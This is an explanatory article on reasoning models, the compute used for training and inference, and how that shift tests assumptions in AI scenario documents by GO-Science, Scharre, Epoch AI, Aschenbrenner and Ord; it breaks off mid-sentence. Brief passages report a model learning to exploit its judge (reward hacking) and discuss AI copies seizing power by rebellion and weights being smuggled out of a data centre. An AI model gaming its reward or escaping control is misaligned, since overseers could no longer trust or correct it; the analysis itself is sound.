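# Reasoning models and inference-time compute: how the shift of 2024–2025 tested the assumptions of AI scenarios

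## How reasoning models work and where their compute goes

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and by early 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all built the same ability into their main models. The new models did far better than their predecessors at mathematics, programming and science. Most earlier thinking about AI had not accounted for the computation they use in reinforcement learning and in producing each answer.

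This caused problems for people who write scenarios. A scenario is a story about one way the future could go, usually written as part of a set. Governments, companies and research groups use scenarios to test how a plan or policy would work in different futures. The writers need not think any single scenario is likely, but they have to make some assumptions, either in every scenario or as the basis of a particular one. These assumptions can matter more than the events in the story, because a plan that looks good in the scenario may fail if an assumption is wrong. Before o1, most AI scenarios assumed that training compute identifies the models that matter, that a trained model is cheap to run, and that new capabilities spread slowly from a few large developers. These assumptions depend on a view of how developers make and run models, and of how much compute each stage uses.

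### From raw text to an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text split into tokens, which average roughly three-quarters of a word in English, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, determine those probabilities. To produce an answer, software uses the probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text, and runs the function again on the longer text, so the function runs once for every token of the answer.

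Pretraining is the first and traditionally the largest stage of making a model. The developer starts with random parameters, feeds in trillions of tokens of text and code, and after each batch adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Log-perplexity, the model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen, falls during training. The result is a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any document but does not consistently respond to questions with answers.

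Post-training is all the training after that. The developer may fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers. The developer may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Until 2024, developers usually used post-training to turn a base model into a polite and useful assistant.

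Inference means running a model. Developers run models after training to answer users' requests, and during training to produce attempts or data from which a model then learns. Reasoning models need a lot of both kinds of inference. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) builds its analysis on the difference between them. The developer pays for inference at deployment again with every request, but pays only once for inference during training and keeps the improvement.

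### Counting the compute

The unit for all this is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Two rules of thumb cover most of what follows. If N is the number of parameters, then:

- generating one token costs about 2N FLOP;
- training on one token costs about 6N FLOP, so a whole training run costs about 6 × parameters × tokens.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived both in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The 2 is there because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition as a token passes through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. This takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because the computer has to work out gradients for both the weights and the inputs to each layer, according to the appendix to *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing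 model. Adding 4 for the backward pass to 2 for the forward pass gives the factor of 6 for training. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on scaling, still uses this factor.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with N = 10^11 (a hundred billion) active parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. Only active parameters count here because many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rest require no arithmetic. The developer then runs reinforcement learning in which the model generates 10^12 tokens and learns from all of them. Each of these tokens takes 2N operations to generate and 6N to learn from, for a total of 8N.

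| Activity | Tokens | FLOP per token | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.5 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^11 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10^12 | 8 × 10^11 | 8 × 10^23 |
| One 500-token answer | 500 | 2 × 10^11 | 10^14 |
| One 50,000-token chain of thought | 50,000 | 2 × 10^11 | 10^16 |

Reinforcement learning on this scale adds about 9% to the compute used for pretraining. An answer with a long chain of thought takes a hundred times as much compute as a short answer from the same model. Running the model would use as much compute as pretraining it after 90 billion short answers, or after 900 million with long chains of thought.

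A user can also ask for several attempts at the same question. The formula in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) counts the compute for the prompt once and the compute for the generated tokens once per attempt, so 64 attempts of 50,000 tokens each take about 6.4 × 10^17 FLOP.

The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its DeepSeek-V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, pretraining comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* defends against doubters.

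The rules leave out attention, the operation in which a model compares each token it processes with the earlier tokens in the text. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer, so it matters more for reasoning models than it did before. Kaplan and colleagues dropped this term because they worked with texts of 1,024 tokens. In their formula, the fraction attention adds to the compute is about the text's length divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values the model carries for each token). A conventional model with 10^11 parameters might have 80 layers and a width of 10,000. Attention then adds a negligible 0.4% for a 500-token answer, but about 40% for a 50,000-token chain of thought. Developers have found ways to reduce this extra compute, so the figure is a rough guide, but the simple rule underestimates the compute used for long answers.

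The price of a token depends on how fully an operator uses its machines as well as on the FLOP count. Chips generating text spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, and operators keep the cost down by serving many users at once.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1. The best public account of such training is *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), which describes in detail how DeepSeek trained its R1 model. DeepSeek began with an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, without first fine-tuning it on human-written examples of reasoning.

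Training uses problems whose answers a program can check. For mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For competitive programming, it runs the model's code against test cases. The R1 data also included multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles, but no mathematical proofs, because proofs are hard to check automatically.

1. Take 32 questions. A fixed template tells the model to write its reasoning first and its answer afterwards, each inside its own pair of tags.
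2. Have the model write 16 separate answers to each question, 512 in all. Chance plays a part in the choice of each token, so the answers differ.
3. Score each answer by rule. A correct final answer earns a reward, and so does keeping to the format. Nobody marks the reasoning itself.
4. Compare each answer with the others to the same question. Its "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
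5. Adjust the parameters so that the tokens in above-average answers become more probable and those in below-average answers less so.

In step 4, suppose every answer keeps to the format and 4 of the 16 are correct. The average reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, it gets +3.87, and the update strongly favours whatever the model did in that answer. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the question contributes nothing to the update. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

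This method is called group relative policy optimization. The older standard method trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how well a half-finished answer will turn out. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for that second model, which saves memory and compute. To keep updates from becoming too large, the formula limits how much a single update can gain from changing an answer's probability, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

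DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps. On the 2024 papers of the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. The answers also grew longer during training, although the reward did not depend on length, evidently because longer answers were correct more often and the updates favoured correct answers. The model began to check its work and to go back and try other approaches, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. After step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.

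If every answer had run to the maximum length, R1-Zero would have generated about 2.1 × 10^11 tokens during reinforcement learning. At 8N FLOP per token, that is 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2% of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Including attention and the reference copy would raise this estimate, while using the actual answer lengths would lower it, since Guo and colleagues describe chains of hundreds to thousands of tokens. A few per cent looks like a safe upper limit. With this training, the base model went from solving about one AIME problem in six to solving more than three in four.

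Reinforcement learning may not have done all of this from scratch. DeepSeek's pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues think the base model could already produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning then picked out and strengthened. If they are right, the small amount DeepSeek spent on reinforcement learning achieved so much because the company had already spent a large amount on pretraining.

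The 9% share in the worked example is an assumption, and a developer can choose to use ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning. Ord cites a report that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 as on pretraining.

R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek made R1 itself in four stages, which Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* also describes. It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable chains of thought. It then ran reinforcement learning as before, with an added reward for keeping to one language. Next it had the resulting model write many answers, kept the good ones, and fine-tuned on about 600,000 of these together with 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other ordinary tasks. Finally,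 it ran 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning, this time on general requests as well as checkable problems.

The later stages raised the AIME score only from 77.9% to 79.8%. They raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to general requests, from 24.7% to 87.6%. So the model had most of its reasoning ability after the first experiment, and the later stages made it pleasant to use.

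The method depends on how well answers can be checked. No program can tell a good reply to a general request from a bad one, so DeepSeek had to use a second model as the judge. It did so only in the final 400 training steps, because with longer training the model learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which researchers call reward hacking. Checking answers to software engineering tasks takes so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on them, and R1 improved little on DeepSeek-V3 at such tasks. In early 2025, at least, the gains were largest where answers could be checked quickly and with little compute.

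### The two charts OpenAI published with o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, a post that opens with two scatter plots. Both show the share of AIME problems that o1 solved on a single attempt. One plots this against train-time compute, by which OpenAI meant the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against test-time compute, meaning the compute used on each problem. In both, accuracy climbs steadily as compute increases. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord describes the first as training the model in more effective reasoning techniques and the second as letting it think for longer.

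Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the compute by the same amount, rather than adding the same amount as on an ordinary axis. The marks might stand for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, for example. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. In symbols, accuracy is roughly a + b × log(compute), so the compute you need grows exponentially with the accuracy you want.

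Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems with 10^14 FLOP per answer and gains ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. (OpenAI's post gives no FLOP figures, so the slope here is invented.) It reaches 50% at 10^15, 60% at 10^16 and 70% at 10^17. Going from 60% to 70% therefore takes a hundred times as much additional compute as going from 40% to 50%. The trend must also flatten eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

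The post does give AIME scores for different amounts of compute. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 12% of the problems on average. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised that to 83%, and using a separately trained scoring model to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. So 64 times the compute added nine points, and about a thousand times added nineteen. This is only a rough guide to how scores improve with compute, because repeated attempts use compute differently from longer chains of thought, and scores this close to the ceiling have little room to rise.

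Pretraining also needs large multiples of compute for modest gains, so the logarithmic axis is not unique to reasoning models. Kaplan and colleagues found that log-perplexity falls as a power of training compute with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. Developers kept scaling pretraining for years despite this. A developer who multiplies pretraining compute by ten pays once and spreads the cost over all later users, whereas multiplying test-time compute by ten makes each answer cost ten times as much for as long as anyone uses that setting. Users can, however, reserve that setting for the questions that warrant it. Reinforcement learning is closer to pretraining because the developer pays before release, though a model that has learned to write longer answers also costs more to run.

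### From o1-preview to an adjustable setting

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview to ChatGPT users and selected developers. This early version of o1 solved 45% of the AIME problems, while o1 solved 74%. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, whose best results came at a high cost per task. According to reports that Ord cites, OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to produce training data for o3, which would be a case of inference during training. In January 2025 Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) described a recent shift at the frontier from scaling up training to scaling up the compute used during deployment.

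DeepSeek released R1 that same month as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its parameters and run it. Its low cost and published method quickly attracted other developers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in *Nature* that September, titled *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

At first, users who wanted long reasoning had to switch to a separate model. *The Thinking Dial*, a February 2026 newsletter article, traces how that changed. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could answer at once or reason at length, and let developers limit the number of reasoning tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in mid-2025, included a router that sets the amount of reasoning for each request, and GPT-5.2 in December offered developers five levels, from none to extra-high. In February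 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 offered four levels and by default set its own depth of reasoning, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro offered three levels. By then, readers could no longer tell from a model's name how much compute went into an answer.

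## What scenarios written before September 2024 assumed about compute

Four documents from 2023 and 2024 show how people writing about the future of AI treated compute before o1-preview. One is a set of government scenarios. The other three project how large training runs could become, and they matter because scenario writers need such estimates. The four are a small sample of the field, but they come from a government office, a think tank, a research institute and a former OpenAI researcher, who had quite different reasons for writing.

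### Five futures for the British government

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British ministers on scientific evidence, produced *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). The report grew out of preparations for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The web version is marked as updated in April 2025, seven months after the release of o1-preview, but its text describes the field in late 2023, when GPT-4 was among the leading models.

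The scenarios are meant for testing policies, so GO-Science left out new government interventions. It also left out largely benign futures. With help from more than 70 experts, it sorted 27 uncertainties into five groups: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics. It described two extreme outcomes for each group, which gives 2^5 = 32 combinations. Discarding the ones that seemed implausible or incoherent left 13, and experts then voted to help choose the final five.

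GO-Science discusses compute mainly in terms of who owns AI models and how people access them. At the "controlled" extreme, big technology companies own most of the models, customers use them over the internet, and compute requirements are high. At the "open" extreme, start-ups and open-source developers have more of the market, more people run models on their own machines, and compute requirements are low. GO-Science does not specify here whether it means compute for training or for running models. A model that needed little compute to train but a lot to run would have no obvious place on this scale.

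The experts also judged which extremes fit together. They paired high capability with controlled access because they expected more compute to keep producing better models, at least in the short term, and low capability with open access because smaller developers would catch up if scaling stopped working. Not all five scenarios follow these pairings, as the scores show (1 is low, 5 is high).

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Who builds the leading models | Who can use or run them |
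|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | Open-source developers, with big labs a few weeks behind | Anyone with the skill, including criminals and terrorists |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | Technology giants; smaller developers can't afford the data or compute | Businesses, through tightly controlled interfaces |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | Big labs, start-ups, open-source developers and authoritarian states | Almost anyone, from a wide choice of suppliers |
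| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | One big company, using vast amounts of compute, with other big labs close behind | Paying customers; the weights stay secret |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | Big labs, slowly, with some room for open-source developers to catch up | Mostly skilled people and larger or more technical firms |

In GO-Science's scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI, a chip shortage pushes open-source researchers towards systems that need less compute. In the late 2020s they combine several narrow systems into agents that can plan and carry out long tasks, and the big labs have to catch up. So GO-Science imagined a leap in capability without a giant training run, but the leap came from a new way of combining systems and happened in only one of the five scenarios.

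GO-Science also listed several "drivers of change with more certainty", which it told readers to assume were present, at least to some extent, in all five scenarios. One was that frontier models would keep improving over the next few years, because "bigger models have, in general, been more capable" and industry experts expected the next generation to use ten times as much training compute. Another was that a few companies would probably stay at or near the frontier, because universities and open-source developers could not match their funding. GO-Science expected the leading companies to catch up quickly if an important advance came from outside.

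An official who tests a policy against all five scenarios will therefore learn a lot about how it copes with open or closed access, but much less about what happens if the link between training compute and capability weakens, because only Unpredictable Advanced AI comes close to describing this.

GO-Science gave less attention to the cost of running models. Its chapter on evidence described the servers used to deploy frontier models as extremely costly and energy-intensive, like training. Yet two of the scenarios require deployment to be fairly cheap. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, firms replace people because labour stays expensive relative to deploying AI. In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, a company sells a system that can work on a single task for days or weeks, at a price "affordable to most". GO-Science did not give the price or say how much compute such a task would take.

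### From GPT-4 to a thousand times GPT-4

In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, Scharre (2024) quantified the growth in training compute that GO-Science described in words. Paul Scharre, executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wanted to help policymakers write rules that would still work when models were much larger. He projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s developers would train models with about 1,000 times the compute of GPT-4. Allowing for better algorithms, he put the increase at about a million times.

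The calculation needs only a starting point and three growth rates:

1. Start with GPT-4, which finished training in 2022. Epoch AI estimated that the final training run took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $50 million.
2. Extend the growth in compute. Training compute for the largest models had doubled every 7.0 months since 2015. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, which takes just under six years and so arrives in 2028.
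3. Work out the cost. Better chips doubled the compute a dollar could buy every 25.2 months, and higher spending accounts for the rest of the growth. Since 1/7.0 − 1/25.2 ≈ 1/9.7, the cost of the largest run doubles every 9.7 months.
4. See when the money runs out. Scharre assumed that a large company could spend tens of billions of dollars a year, judging by budgets such as Meta's capital expenditure of $32 billion in 2022. The cost of a training run reaches about $10 billion in 2028, when compute is about 1,000 times GPT-4's.
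5. Add the algorithms. Researchers were halving the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models every 8.4 months. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for this, so here it means the compute a developer would have needed with the methods of 2022. Since 1/7.0 + 1/8.4 ≈ 1/3.8, it doubles every 3.8 months and passes a million times GPT-4's level after a little over six years.

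In a second version, Scharre lengthened the doubling time for cost by 1.5 months each year, an amount he called arbitrary, and assumed that chips would stop improving between 2027 and 2035 as transistors approached the size of an atom. He did not expect costs to double at a constant rate until they reached the limit and then suddenly stop growing.

| | 2024 | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current trends: cost of the final run | $280 million | $3.6 billion | $50 billion |
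| Current trends: compute relative to GPT-4 | 10 × | 380 × | 13,000 × |
| Current trends: effective compute relative to GPT-4 | 80 × | 50,000 × | 40 million × |
| With limits: cost of the final run | $220 million | $1.2 billion | $4.3 billion |
| With limits: compute relative to GPT-4 | 9 × | 100 × | 900 × |
| With limits: effective compute relative to GPT-4 | 60 × | 20,000 × | 3 million × |

The thousandfold figure holds up well within this model. The limits delay it by only about two years, and the range of growth rates that Scharre considered plausible moves the date by about a year either way. The millionfold figure is much less certain, because roughly half of it (counting in doublings) comes from algorithms. Scharre's 95% confidence interval for the algorithmic doubling time is 5.3 to 13 months. Over six years, doubling every 13 months gives a gain of about 46 times, while doubling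 every 5.3 months gives about 12,000 times.

To connect compute with what models can do, Scharre relied on scaling laws like those of Kaplan and colleagues, and on a 2023 analysis by Owen, who found that language models' overall benchmark scores rose fairly smoothly with scale, even though scores on individual tasks changed erratically. Scharre declined to predict what a model with a million times GPT-4's effective compute could do, although he thought past experience pointed to entirely new capabilities. His projection gives dates for growth in compute, but readers have to infer most of what that growth would mean for capabilities.

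He also discussed several ways he could be wrong about the input. Developers might run short of good training text or fail to make hundreds of thousands of chips work together, but AI revenue might let companies spend more than he assumed. Apart from one sentence on gains from prompting, chain-of-thought reasoning and linked models, he did not consider what developers might achieve by using compute after training.

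### Few developers at the front, and others some years behind

In the projection, the cost of the largest run doubles every 9.7 months, so each year fewer organisations can afford one. Scharre expected this to lead to "an oligopoly at the frontier of research". If costs exceeded what companies could afford, he thought the field might shrink to a handful of governments, such as the United States, China and the European Union.

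Meanwhile, the cost of matching an existing model falls. At Scharre's rates, the compute that chips provide per dollar doubles every 25.2 months and algorithms halve the compute needed every 8.4 months, so the cost halves about every 6.3 months. Training a model equal to GPT-4 would cost $50 million in 2022, $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026. Scharre put the fall over five years at roughly a thousandfold. His rates give about 740-fold, but the difference matters little to the argument.

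These rates imply that a developer with a tenth of the leader's money can match the leader's current model after about 21 months, and one with a hundredth of the money can match it after about 42 months. By then the leader will have better models, so the followers stay behind.

Scharre called this rapid proliferation, which is a fair description for a technology that initially costs billions of dollars. He thought it could go faster once training became cheap enough for someone willing to publish the weights. Open-source developers had taken 35 months to produce an equivalent of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, but 14 months for GPT-3 and seven for GPT-3.5. He also said the spread might slow down, because much of the fall in cost depends on researchers sharing better algorithms, and leading companies had begun to keep theirs secret.

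Scharre applied the same reasoning to China, which American export controls cut off from the best chips. If the controls worked perfectly, a developer limited to chips from 2020 would pay about ten times as much as its rivals for a frontier training run by 2027. But better algorithms alone would cut the cost of a GPT-4-level run from $50 million in 2022 to $7 million in 2024. He concluded that the controls would price Chinese developers out of the frontier but delay their access to any particular capability by only two or three years.

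All these prices are for a final training run. Scharre did not estimate the cost of using the model afterwards, either for a company serving customers or for someone who had downloaded the weights.

### Larger runs by 2030, and millions of copies

Scharre based his limits mainly on budgets and chips. In August 2024, a few weeks before o1-preview came out, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a study of the physical limits. Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year. The study considered four constraints that might stop this growth: electric power, chip manufacturing, the supply of training data, and the unavoidable delays as data moves through a very large model during training. It estimated the largest training run each constraint would allow in 2030.

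Power was the tightest limit, at about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, followed by chips at about 9 × 10^29. Data and latency would allow larger runs, though the estimate for data was especially uncertain. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, an increase Epoch AI compared to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. A run of this size is close to Scharre's figure for 2030 on current trends and about ten times his figure with limits.

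Epoch AI assessed what was feasible and noted that developers would have to be willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, but it did not claim that they would. Its estimate for chips allowed for competition among several companies, each of which would need some chips to serve its users. The study therefore treated inference as a use of chips that leaves fewer for training. Epoch AI did not try to work out whether the same chips might produce more capability if developers used them for longer answers.

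Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, made much bolder claims in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He counted progress in orders of magnitude, meaning factors of ten. Training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and algorithms were adding about another half. (Scharre's doubling times are equivalent to 0.52 and 0.43 orders of magnitude a year.) Aschenbrenner expected compute and algorithms together to increase effective compute by about five orders of magnitude, or 100,000 times, from GPT-4 to the end of 2027. He separately counted gains from techniques applied after pretraining, such as letting models think for longer.

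Aschenbrenner also projected that, around 2026, a training cluster would have the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips, cost tens of billions of dollars and draw about a gigawatt of power. By 2030, the largest cluster would cost more than a trillion dollars and draw about 100 gigawatts, over a fifth of US electricity production. Scharre assumed that private money would run out in the tens of billions, but Aschenbrenner thought revenue from AI would pay for the growth.

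The most important step in his argument comes after training. Once a company had a model that could do the work of an AI researcher, it could run copies on its whole fleet of chips, which he put at tens of millions by 2027. He estimated that these AI researchers would be equivalent to perhaps 100 million human ones, and would soon work at many times human speed. They might then fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, which would take AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

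### Three premises

The claim common to all four documents is that training compute tracks capability. This applies to rank as well as growth. If the claim holds, the models trained with the most compute are also the most capable, and people can find them by looking for the largest training runs. Governments had begun to write rules on this basis, and Scharre discussed one of them, an American reporting requirement for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. None of the four documents treated compute as the only cause of progress. But when Scharre and Aschenbrenner adjusted for better algorithms, they still gave each model a single number, fixed when training ends.

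The claim that a trained model takes little compute to run follows from how much less compute it takes to generate a token than to pretrain the model. The model in the earlier worked example needs 9 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain and 2 × 10^11 FLOP to generate a token. If pretraining takes 100 days, the same computers could afterwards generate about 4.5 × 10^11 tokens a day. At 100 tokens a minute, which Aschenbrenner took as the pace of human thought, they could run about three million copies continuously. The real number would be lower, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train models, but still very large.

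In these accounts, a new capability could arrive everywhere at once because a company that can afford to train a model already owns enough machines to run it on an enormous scale. But that scale depends on how many tokens a piece of work takes. If the model has to generate a hundred tokens for every one a person would need, the number of workers falls from three million to 30,000.

The claim about who leads and who follows assumes that training is the main expense. In this view, a few developers stay at the frontier because only they can pay for the largest training runs, and everyone else gains the same capabilities as the cost of a given run falls. The four documents differ more on this point than on the other two.

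| Document | Training compute tracks capability | A trained model is cheap to run | A few developers lead, and others follow as training gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science | Stated for the next few years, behind all five scenarios; one includes a low-compute breakthrough | Needed in two scenarios, though the evidence chapter calls deployment costly | A few leaders expected for the next few years; open after that |
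| Scharre | Stated, and the basis of the projection | Unsaid | Stated, with prices and dates |
| Epoch AI | Stated, as the reason to study larger runs | Unsaid; some chips go to serving users | A few leaders implied by the cost; nothing on how capabilities spread |
| Aschenbrenner | Stated, together with algorithms and later techniques | Stated, and essential to his argument about automated research | A few leaders expected; open-source developers may find it harder to compete, and rivals may steal secrets |

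The agreement in the column on training compute is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the sources drew on Epoch AI. Scharre took his starting point and growth rate for compute from it, GO-Science printed its data on model size and training compute, and Aschenbrenner used its estimates. The dataset Scharre used recorded parameters, training data and training compute, where outsiders could find or estimate them. No comparable record existed of how much compute developers used to run their models, which may be part of why so few people projected it.

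Scharre's account of how capabilities spread ends when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anybody can then download them. But the capability spreads only if the people who download the model can also afford to run it, a premise Scharre leaves unstated. Scharre had little reason to check this premise when chatbots answered in a few hundred tokens.

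## The view that the shift breaks scenarios built on training runs

Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), published five months after o1-preview, challenged several premises, including the premise that a trained model is cheap to run. Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, argued that many ideas in AI governance came from a period when developers improved models by making training runs larger, and that this period was ending.

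Ord's evidence was press reports that models much larger than GPT-4 had disappointed their developers, possibly because good training text was running out. In a later interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he added GPT-4.5 as an example. OpenAI had used about ten times as much compute for it as for GPT-4, but launched it quietly, said it was not a frontier model, and soon announced plans to withdraw it. Ord acknowledged that some people thought GPT-4.5 was impressive.

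Ord also cited Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* as a picture of the future that extended the pretraining trend far beyond the point where it seemed to have slowed. This is only partly fair, since Aschenbrenner had also counted other sources of progress. Ord's argument most weakens Aschenbrenner's boldest prediction, a huge workforce of automated AI researchers, because it depends on cheap inference.

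### Paying once or paying every time

Ord's conclusions depend on whether developers pay for the extra inference with every request or only once, during training. In the interview he compared this to the difference between a flow and a stock.

He expected developers to do both, but considered each separately because some of their effects are opposite. Inference at deployment would make the arrival of powerful AI more gradual, while inference during training could make it faster and harder to foresee.

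### If the extra compute goes to users

Ord began by supposing that base models stay near the level of GPT-4, or improve slowly, while longer answers provide most of the gains. To compare such models with ones made by pretraining alone, he suggested a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

The 0.7 comes from earlier estimates that ten times the inference improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times the pretraining. By this rule, 100 times the inference is equivalent to about 25 times the pretraining (100^0.7 ≈ 25). Ord warned against relying on the formula too much, because the gain varies a lot from task to task.

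Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had estimated that a developer could run millions of copies of a model on the chips used to train it. Longer answers reduce that number. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. The developer could instead keep all the copies and run them at a hundredth of the speed. Amodei had put the speed of AI systems at 10 to 100 times a human's, so the copies would then work at human speed or slower.

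Ord's 1% is a little too low for the comparison he describes, which is with an equally capable model made by pretraining. Developers who scale up pretraining usually increase parameters and data by the same factor, so 25 times the compute means five times the parameters, and each token takes five times as much compute to generate. The larger model would therefore run only a fifth as many copies, which raises Ord's figure to about 5%. That is still a severe cut, and it would reduce Aschenbrenner's 100 million AI researchers to about five million.

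The cut also matters for scenarios in which AI systems seize power through sheer numbers. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that there might not be enough chips in the world to run all the copies the first superhuman system would need for a rebellion. That is less reassuring if the system is so much cleverer than its opponents that it needs only a few copies.

Ord's next claim is about price. The steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took roughly 100 times more compute. Suppose that a system able to transform the economy is two more such steps away, a factor of 10,000. If pretraining provides them, the system might do human-level work for $1 an hour. If inference provides them, Ord said, the same work might cost $10,000 an hour, far more than a person. (His rule of thumb, with the same allowance for the larger model's parameters, gives about $5,000.)

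At that price few people would use the system at first. New groups would start using it as the price fell to $5,000, then $2,000, then $1,000, so the pace of change would depend on how fast AI gets cheaper rather than on when a training run finishes. Wiblin suggested that costs might fall nearly tenfold a year, which would take a $10,000 system to $10 in about three years. Ord replied that the fall must stop somewhere, possibly while the system is still too expensive for most work. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts more weight on how quickly the cost of a given capability falls.

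An expensive first system would have some advantages. Safety researchers could study it before it was widely used, and governments could see what was coming. Ord imagined a six-hour demonstration to the United Nations General Assembly at $1 million an hour, and thought it might be worth the money.

Expensive inference also makes a model's weights less valuable to anyone who steals them or downloads them legally. In the earlier worked example, pretraining takes as much compute as 900 million long answers. A thief who wants to serve nine billion long answers must still pay for all of them, so stealing the weights saves only about 9% of the total cost. But someone who wants answers to a thousand questions about biological weapons saves almost the whole cost. Ord added this exception in the October 2025 version of his paper, along with the point that more models could reach a dangerous level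 if a user is willing to spend heavily on a few tasks. A model that relies on long answers can also be easier to smuggle out of a data centre, because it can have fewer parameters than an equally capable one made by pretraining, so its weights take up less space.

Access would become less equal. For a while, about $20 a month had bought anyone the best chatbot available. OpenAI then introduced a subscription at ten times the price for the version that used the most inference. Ord thought more such tiers would follow, although a tier that costs ten times as much brings in less revenue if it attracts fewer than a tenth of the customers. He worried most about use outside the market, where a company or its government might apply a million times the normal amount of inference to a task of its own.

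The industry might also become less concentrated. When training is the main cost, each additional customer costs little to serve, so companies have a strong reason to win as many as possible, and the market tends to end up with a few large firms. If most of the cost comes from serving customers, smaller firms have a better chance. Developers could also spread inference across many sites, especially when a model makes several independent attempts at a problem, whereas conventional training needs its chips close together. Governments would then find it harder to track progress by watching the largest data centres, and would lose some of the influence they have when a company needs permission for a new power plant.

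Finally, a training-compute threshold could miss a model that reaches a dangerous level through inference.

### If the extra compute goes into training

Ord described two ways to use inference during training. The simpler one is to have a reasoning model write many proofs and programs, check them, and add the best to the pretraining data for the next base model. If a shortage of good text held pretraining back, this could start it growing again. Ord found this possibility "not so interesting from an AI governance perspective", because it would restore the old pattern. That would also preserve scenario writers' premise about training compute, so the possibility matters a great deal to them.

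The other way is to repeat a cycle of amplification and distillation. Amplification means using more inference to get better results from a model than it gives immediately. Distillation means training a model to produce those better results without the extra inference. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in this way:

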